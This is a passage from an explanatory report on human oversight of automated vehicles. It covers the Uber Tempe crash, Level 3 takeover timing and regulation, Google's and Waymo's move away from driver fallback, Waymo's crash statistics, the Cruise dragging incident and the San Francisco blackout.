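|---|---|---|---|
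| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detected her; operator looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
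| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Software recognised an emergency and held back braking; operator looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounded; software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

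The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and kept tracking her, but the software misinterpreted the data. Whenever it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians who intended to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely met people doing so and trained for it with motorised dummies.

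When the software recognised the danger, stopping in time already required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in deceleration. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she received no alert when it began.

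Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, which was reasonable. Over the previous year and a half, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused these collisions, but a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is presumably more likely to be hit from behind.

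After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash entirely. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. With that limit, a car that began braking the moment the software recognised the emergency would still have hit her at roughly 30 miles per hour.

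### What the Volvo's own system would have done

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system, City Safety, that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done if Vasquez had not reacted. It ran 20 versions of the crash with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 miles per hour.

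City Safety would have begun braking only a fifth of a second before Uber's software recognised an emergency. Most of the benefit would have come from braking hard straight away.

Seventeen out of 20 is probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at close to 43 miles per hour, the top speed at which City Safety was designed to handle pedestrians. The 9% reduction in real crashes suggests that such systems often fail to help in less controlled conditions. However, a physical test gives Volvo's result some support. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting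 it.

### Two controllers and one set of brakes

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. METRO Magazine had earlier reported from the preliminary investigation that Uber disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior".

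Unlike the driver monitoring in Teslas and Fords, City Safety did not depend on a person's attention. As far as anyone can tell, it would have worked about as well with software driving as with a person. Uber switched it off because it conflicted with the self-driving software.

Such conflicts are hard to avoid because an independent safety system is useful only if it can overrule whatever is driving, which means it can also do so wrongly. A human driver can usually make sense of unexpected braking and adapt, but for driving software, engineers must decide in advance what happens when its plan and the safety system disagree.

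The NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety, the Volvo system it replaced. For example, City Safety would brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, but Uber's software would not.

Uber was also able to fix the conflict. When it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on while its own software drove. Its engineers had moved their radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority in different circumstances. They had also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's history when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a newer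 version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where it had tested before. The 49% reduction in ordinary rear-end crashes also doesn't show how much emergency braking adds to driving software, because it was measured with human drivers, who get distracted and follow too closely. Software may make fewer of those mistakes and more of other kinds. An independent system would help most in situations where the main one fails and it doesn't, as was probably the case with City Safety in Tempe.

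### One operator instead of two

With City Safety off and Uber's software withholding emergency braking, only the operator could prevent the crash. Uber had also weakened that protection. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in the car.

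The second person had been an extra pair of eyes and, the NTSB adds, had also reminded the driver of the driver's duties. That seems important, because it is hard to imagine Vasquez watching her phone for long next to a colleague. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

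The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout, and she wasn't looking at the road. Her lawyers dispute that she was watching the show. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, they said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. Investigators who visited at night found visibility considerably better than in the car's video, which makes the road look very dark and shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving slowly in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

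Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Nobody had reported Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. The few checks Uber did make caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, which gave it good reason to check more often. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

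The NTSB attributes Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, the drop in attention that Bainbridge described in operators of reliable equipment. The agency cites evidence of such complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

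Streaming a show at work is also misconduct that some people would commit in any job, so we can't tell from one case how much of it the automation caused. But Uber had selected its operators for their driving records, trained them for at least three weeks, told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, and threatened to fire them for using a phone. Private drivers get none of this. If complacency can set in under those conditions, better training is unlikely to be enough.

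After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system is stricter than the attention warnings in private cars because another person learns of the lapse. Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' job was, according to Streetsblog USA.

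### Who was held responsible

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Uber faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on whether to charge the company to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She also concluded that the crash video was probably inaccurate and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen.

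Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, while the prosecutor told the court that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

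Only Vasquez, the operator, was convicted of a crime, but the NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, attributed the crash partly to others. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's lack of oversight.

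## Level 3 cars: asking the driver to take over

Uber's operator had to watch a car that almost always drove well, and she stopped watching. A Level 3 driver is allowed to watch a film while the car drives, and has to drive again only when the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving within a set time. This oversight tool works only if the driver can stop watching the film, take the wheel, and make sense of the traffic in that time.

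### From the request to a stopped car

The car has to recognise that it is near a limit. It can know some limits in advance, such as the exit where its motorway route ends, but others appear without warning, such as roadworks, heavy rain or a load that has fallen off a lorry. The car then alerts the driver. The driver has to notice the signal, put down whatever they are holding, look up, get their hands and feet to the controls and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. If the driver does nothing, the car slows down and stops.

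Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They note that the time drivers take to get ready at the controls varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time until they consciously control the car varies much more. A driver who is gripping the wheel may therefore still be unaware of the car in the next lane.

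The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows 130 km/h, but a car may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while coming to a stop. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

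If the car knows of a limit in advance, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the limit even if the driver never responds. If the limit is unexpected, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation then sets this timetable:

- At 0 seconds, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Anything the driver was watching on the car's own screens stops.
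- By 4 seconds, the car makes the warning more intense and must include a physical cue such as vibration.
- From 10 seconds, if the driver still hasn't responded, the car may begin to stop by itself. It may begin sooner only after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes.

While stopping, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, a little over half the level that Uber treated as an emergency. It turns on its hazard lights and heads for the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder. A car that can't change lanes stops in its own lane. The driver then has to restart the engine before using the system again.

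The ten seconds are the shortest time that the car normally waits for the driver before starting its own fallback, which may be only a slow stop in a motorway lane. The car must keep driving during the wait, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. These rules are stricter than SAE International's definition of Level 3, because they require the car to have a fallback of its own.

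The rules also require driver monitoring, but while Level 2 cars check that the driver is paying attention, a Level 3 car only has to check that the driver is able to take over. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A driver absorbed in a book passes this test, and one who dozes off just after passing it could sleep for up to 45 seconds before the takeover request.

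### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, was 2.72 seconds.

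The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment that told them to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. Much of this range reflects how long people chose to take, because drivers who have more time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they drive.

Some of the differences do reflect how quickly people could respond. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average. Drivers also took 1.41 seconds longer to respond to a request they could only see than to one they could also hear or feel, though few studies compared these directly. The second time drivers took over in an experiment, they responded one second faster. That matters because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a driver on a real motorway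 may not have seen a takeover request for weeks.

Zhang and colleagues point out that average times are also a poor guide to safety, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Groups with longer average times also had more varied times, so the average is still some indication of how slow the slowest responses were. But studies usually left out the drivers who matter most, those who never responded.

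Nearly all of the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. People may respond slowly in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt, or quickly because they know their takeovers are being tested. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. These were presumably test drivers who were already watching the road. If so, we can't infer much from the average about how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

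Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied how drivers take back control when nothing is urgent. Twenty-six people used an automated driving system in a simulator, sometimes monitoring it and sometimes reading a newspaper. When they were reading, they took longer to respond and their response times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

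The 25.7 seconds is one person's slowest response under no time pressure, so it doesn't show that anyone needs that long in an emergency. But the requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so nobody had time to become absorbed in a film, let alone fall asleep. The study doesn't show how the same people would respond after an hour of uneventful driving.

### The figures that Google cited

Google cited longer takeover times in October 2015, when it explained why it had decided against cars that hand control back to a driver. In the passage reproduced by The Verge Today (2015), Google said the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had found that drivers need five to eight seconds to regain control safely. It also cited an August 2015 NHTSA study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control.

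The second study is probably *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), which NHTSA published that month. Virginia Tech also ran this study, so the two figures appear to come from the same institute. One co-author worked on Google's self-driving car project and another at General Motors. According to slides published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme, the study had three experiments. One used a Lexus with a prototype system that could simulate Level 3 driving on a test track.

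Google's involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and data from a real car is useful. But they measure different things from the 2.72-second average. The 17 seconds is how long the slowest participants took. The five to eight seconds is the time needed to regain control *safely*, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the time to the driver's first action. A driver can brake within three seconds and need several more to understand why the car requested a takeover.

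### How well people drive after taking over

Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* refers to growing evidence that automation makes people drive worse when they take over in critical situations. Eriksson warned that if drivers get too little notice, for example seven seconds, they may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such reactions may be justified when a crash is imminent, but at a routine motorway exit they create a new danger.

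Researchers therefore distinguish the takeover time from the *time budget*, which is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. The difference between the two is what the driver has left for understanding the situation and acting on it:

margin = time budget − takeover time

Experimenters have often given distracted drivers a budget of 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite work suggesting that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation and may be too short for most of them. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed Liang and colleagues to make the comparison, the recommended margin averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One experiment compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

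The UN's ten seconds looks reasonable by this standard, at least for an average driver. A much longer wait might not be better. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve and then worsen as drivers get more time, partly because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm. They would rather have the car predict how long the particular driver will need and set the wait accordingly. That seems sensible, but the car could also get this prediction wrong, and they acknowledge that the approach needs more research.

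### Ten seconds and the slowest driver

Suppose a driver takes 25.7 seconds to respond, the slowest time in the Southampton study, in a car that follows the UN timetable. The car keeps a constant speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in the first 10 seconds | Car has stopped after | Total distance | Driver responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 14.2 s | 201 m | 11.5 s after the stop |
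| 95 km/h | 264 m | 16.6 s | 351 m | 9.1 s after the stop |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 19.0 s | 524 m | 6.7 s after the stop |

The takeover request fails at all three speeds because the driver responds only after the car has stopped. The car avoids hitting whatever lies ahead because it stops itself. If it relied on this driver alone, it would travel 928 metres at 130 km/h before the driver took control, so it would have to detect a situation it couldn't handle almost a kilometre in advance.

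A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. The danger is greater at 130 km/h than in a traffic jam, which is presumably why the regulation requires faster cars to be able to change lanes as they stop.

Takeover requests also do little about sudden hazards. At 130 km/h, a car that detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead will reach it in five and a half seconds. An average driver might have touched the controls by then, but with less margin than most researchers recommend, so the car has to brake by itself. Takeover requests are better suited to problems the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway or worsening weather. They can't replace the constant attention that a Level 2 driver is supposed to provide.

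### Who is liable while the car drives

In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that these systems perform the driving task instead of the driver. So if a car listed as self-driving causes a crash while driving itself, British law makes the insurer pay the victims. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. In Germany the car's owner remains liable to the victims, but a maker can be liable for a defective system. Mercedes went further, saying publicly that it would accept responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system caused while working as designed.

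The driver keeps some responsibility. German law requires drivers to resume control without undue delay when the car requests it, or when the system obviously can no longer handle the situation. If the car crashes eight seconds after a request, people could therefore dispute whether the driver should already have taken over. To help settle such disputes, United Nations rules require a data recorder that shows how the driver and the system interacted, and the driver can't switch the system on unless the recorder works.

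This differs greatly from the Uber case, in which only the operator was convicted of a crime. It also gives the maker a financial reason to issue takeover requests early and to restrict the conditions in which the system may drive.

### The Level 3 cars that reached customers

Those conditions have been very restrictive. Audi announced a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon in 2017, for motorway traffic up to 60 km/h, but never released it to customers. It dropped the plan in 2020, shortly before the UN adopted a regulation under which it could have sought approval. Honda introduced a system in Japan in March 2021 for expressway traffic jams, which worked up to about 50 km/h. It leased out only 100 cars with the system, all Legend saloons priced at about 11 million yen.

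Mercedes offered its Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* dates its introduction to 2022, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* to 2021, the year German regulators approved it. At first it worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h. At the end of 2024 the regulator raised the limit to 95 km/h, which is still slow for a motorway where many people drive at 130.

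BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. It cost €6,000 and worked up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. Both companies' customers paid several thousand euros for a system that let them look away from the road mostly in heavy traffic.

BMW and Mercedes both dropped the feature from their updated 2026 models. According to heise online, BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, and Mercedes removed its version for lack of interest. Both outlets also point to the cost, especially of the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, but this seems to be their own explanation, not the companies'.

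The replacement is a Level 2 system. BMW charges €1,450 for the iX3 version, and both outlets expect a similar price on the 7 Series. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must keep watching the road. The system works at more than twice the Level 3 system's top speed for about a quarter of the price, which helps explain why Level 3 sold poorly. But the change is a step back for oversight, because BMW again relies on the driver's constant attention, now at a higher speed.

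Neither company cited crashes during handovers, and there seem to be no publicly known crashes traced to a failed takeover in either system. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people bought these cars, they drove slowly while the system was on, and neither company appears to have published how often its customers received takeover requests or how they responded. Even 10,000 requests without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 crashes per 10,000. The withdrawals are evidence that people wouldn't pay much for Level 3 in traffic jams, but they provide very little evidence about whether takeover requests work.

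### The makers still pursuing it

Other companies still think drivers will pay for a car that lets them take their eyes off the road. General Motors plans to introduce "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Volkswagen is pursuing Level 3 in China, where regulators approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for speeds of up to 50 km/h and the other for up to 80 km/h. Electrive describes Mercedes's Drive Pilot as paused, and Mercedes has said it wants a successor that works at up to 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

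The commercial case is that a system that works without supervision at normal motorway speed could give commuters back an hour a day, while a hands-free Level 2 system mainly rests the driver's arms. If the problem with the German systems was that they worked only in slow traffic, raising the speed fixes it. Regulators are also accommodating more automation. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

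But higher speeds make the handover harder. A car at 130 km/h covers more than twice as much ground as one at 60 km/h while it waits for the driver, so it has to detect situations it can't handle from farther away. It also has to be better at pulling off the road when nobody responds. A car that can do both has much of what Level 4 requires, and needs the driver mainly to finish the journey.

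## Google and Waymo: removing the driver as the fallback

Google built a motorway system that relied on a driver as its fallback, tested it with its own employees and decided not to sell it. Its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, then built Level 4 cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Other safety tools had to replace the driver, and some have failed in ways that an attentive driver probably would not have.

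### The commuter trial

By autumn 2012 Google's software drove well enough on freeways that the company wanted people outside the team to try it. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers were all Google employees, who used the project's Lexus cars on their commutes. They drove onto the freeway themselves and switched the system on once they had settled into a lane. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew they would be on camera.

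The volunteers liked the system. One said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But people didn't pay attention as they had promised. One turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was going 65 miles per hour. Google concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It considered ways to keep drivers engaged but decided to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because it also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

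Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had shown journalists previously unreleased videos of employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. Krafcik said the company gave up on driver takeovers a couple of days after the nap. Waymo dated these tests to 2013, as did Krafcik in a speech covered by Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, and the whole project lasted only a few weeks. Google's own 2015 account starts in 2012 and doesn't mention anyone falling asleep. Krafcik joined in 2015, so he did not see the tests firsthand.

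Google appears never to have published data from the trial, such as the number of volunteers or how long they looked away. It also had a commercial interest in the story, which makes the rival approach look dangerous and justifies years of spending on a car Google could not yet sell. Its account appeared in October 2015, the same month Tesla released Autosteer. The behaviour is still easy to believe, because researchers later measured much the same thing in people driving Teslas and Volvos.

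The trial also didn't test an obvious alternative, a strict attention monitor. Google's account describes cameras that recorded the volunteers, but no alerts when they looked away. The trial is therefore evidence only that instructions, a signed promise and the knowledge of being filmed are not enough.

### The test drivers who stayed

Google removed the driver from its plans for the product but kept one in its test cars. California required companies to report "disengagements", times when a test driver took control because the technology had failed or for safety reasons. *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) describes Google's report for September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads.

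In 272 cases the car detected a failure and alerted the driver with a red light and a chime. Drivers responded in 0.84 seconds on average, as one would expect of people who were already watching the road. In another 69 cases, the driver took over for safety reasons. Google replayed these in a simulator to find out what the car would have done by itself. In 13 of them it would have touched another object, and in 10 of the 13 Google's software would have been at fault. (DW's *The human factor of Google's driverless cars* (2016) gives 11 avoided crashes, probably because two of the 13 involved traffic cones.)

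The 13 avoided contacts are the most useful figure for judging oversight tools. A takeover request would probably have prevented none of them, because the car had not recognised that it needed help. Only someone watching the road could have prevented them. The other 56 interventions were unnecessary, at least in the simulator, but a test driver should err on the side of intervening.

Chris Urmson, who led the project, pointed out that only five of the 13 happened in the 370,000 miles driven in 2015. The other eight happened in roughly 54,000 miles in late 2014, so the rate fell from about one per 7,000 miles to one per 74,000. Urmson warned that it could rise again in harder conditions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the next year's report covered 635,868 miles and 124 disengagements of all kinds, or one per 5,100 miles, compared with one per 1,200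 in the previous report.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, argued that the 2015 report showed why a car still needed a driver, and it was right about the cars of that time. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. Without a driver to take over, a Google car would have hit something about four times as often, though some of those contacts would have been too minor to report.

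The test driver was therefore also a way to measure the software. While someone is there to prevent crashes, a developer can count how often the car would have crashed, and remove the driver only once that number is small. This only works if the test driver is watching, as Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe showed.

### What does the driver's work now

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other cities. Its first safety tool is restricting where and when the cars drive, and it can tighten these restrictions when it finds a fault. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 driving systems because a car might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. It had no remedy ready, so it changed the scope of the cars' operation in the meantime, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026). A month earlier it had recalled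 3,791 systems that could slow down and then drive into standing water, according to another notice from NHTSA (2026). Such restrictions are crude, but they work even if nobody notices an individual error in time, provided somebody has already discovered that type of error.

Within the permitted conditions, a car that meets something it doesn't understand can request remote assistance, advice from people outside the vehicle who don't steer it moment by moment. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles a week. The agents answer specific questions from the software rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

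Remote assistance therefore replaces only part of what a driver did. An attentive driver can notice a mistake that the car has missed, whereas a remote agent is alerted only if the car detects a problem. A remote agent might help with failures like the 272 that Google's test cars detected, but not with cases like the 13 avoided contacts.

It is also unclear how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey also objected to Waymo's use of staff abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local driving licence. The companies replied that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

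If a car can't reach its remote staff in time, it is supposed to make itself safe, typically by pulling off the road. Passengers, who have no duty to monitor the car, also have a limited kind of off-switch. In 2017, Dave reported, Waymo's minivans had one button to start the ride and another to ask the car to pull over at its next chance.

Waymo also learns from its whole fleet. It owns the cars, collects reports of their behaviour and can send new software to all of them. A fault seen in one city can lead to a correction in every car, which no individual driver's experience could achieve.

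Waymo's safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a guide to the company's documents, describes a 2023 paper that moved from describing the safety programme to arguing formally for its credibility. Unlike the maker of a driver assistance system, Waymo can't assume that an attentive driver will catch the car's errors. The safety case gives the company and its critics a list of claims to check before the car drives without anyone inside, though it doesn't itself prevent crashes.

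Waymo removed driver monitoring and takeover requests along with the driver, but kept much of the hardware. Krafcik described the commuter trial's system as using cameras, radar and lidar with a large on-board computer, and Waymo's driverless cars still use all of these. Waymo also kept automatic braking. Its 2021 safety report describes backup collision avoidance systems, equivalent to the one Uber had switched off in Tempe, that scan the road and can slow or stop the car if the main software misses something.

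### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

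Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have been in about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 with injuries and human drivers would have had 169. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

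Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, and human drivers' crashes using police records. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

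Other problems are harder to correct. The human figures leave out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo now drives on freeways too, so any freeway miles in its total make its cars look safer than they are. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and neither side's figures include much driving in snow. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That is a sensible standard for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to work out a crash rate for such a driver.

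IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, supports the main conclusion but finds a smaller effect. The researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which leaves room for error. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers also criticised the federal data because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

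Even 271 million miles is too little to settle whether these cars kill fewer people, because American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, or only three or four over that distance. The evidence that the cars injure fewer people is now strong, and it seems very unlikely that keeping a driver as the fallback would have produced a better record. But the figures measure the software, the restrictions and the remote staff together, so they don't show how well any one of the new tools works.

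### Cruise: a safe stop that was not safe

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had many of the same tools. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

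Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The car was following a rule to clear the lane, which makes sense after some collisions. A human driver who had just hit somebody would almost certainly have stayed put and got out to look.

The automatic stop is supposed to protect people when the driving software makes a mistake. Here it relied on the same software to determine what had happened, so one mistake caused both to fail. An independent check, such as a sensor that detects a person under the car, might have allowed the stop to work despite the software's mistake.

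California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's software had failed in the pedestrian crash, and the company had not been open about what happened. Regulators can oversee a driverless fleet only if its operator gives them that information.

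### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars caused problems in the same city by stopping when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

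Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute for ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits more than four minutes. With 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. Waymo's actual numbers were surely different, but a shared group of agents is cheap only as long as the cars don't all need help at once. Cars with human drivers don't have this problem because each has its own driver.

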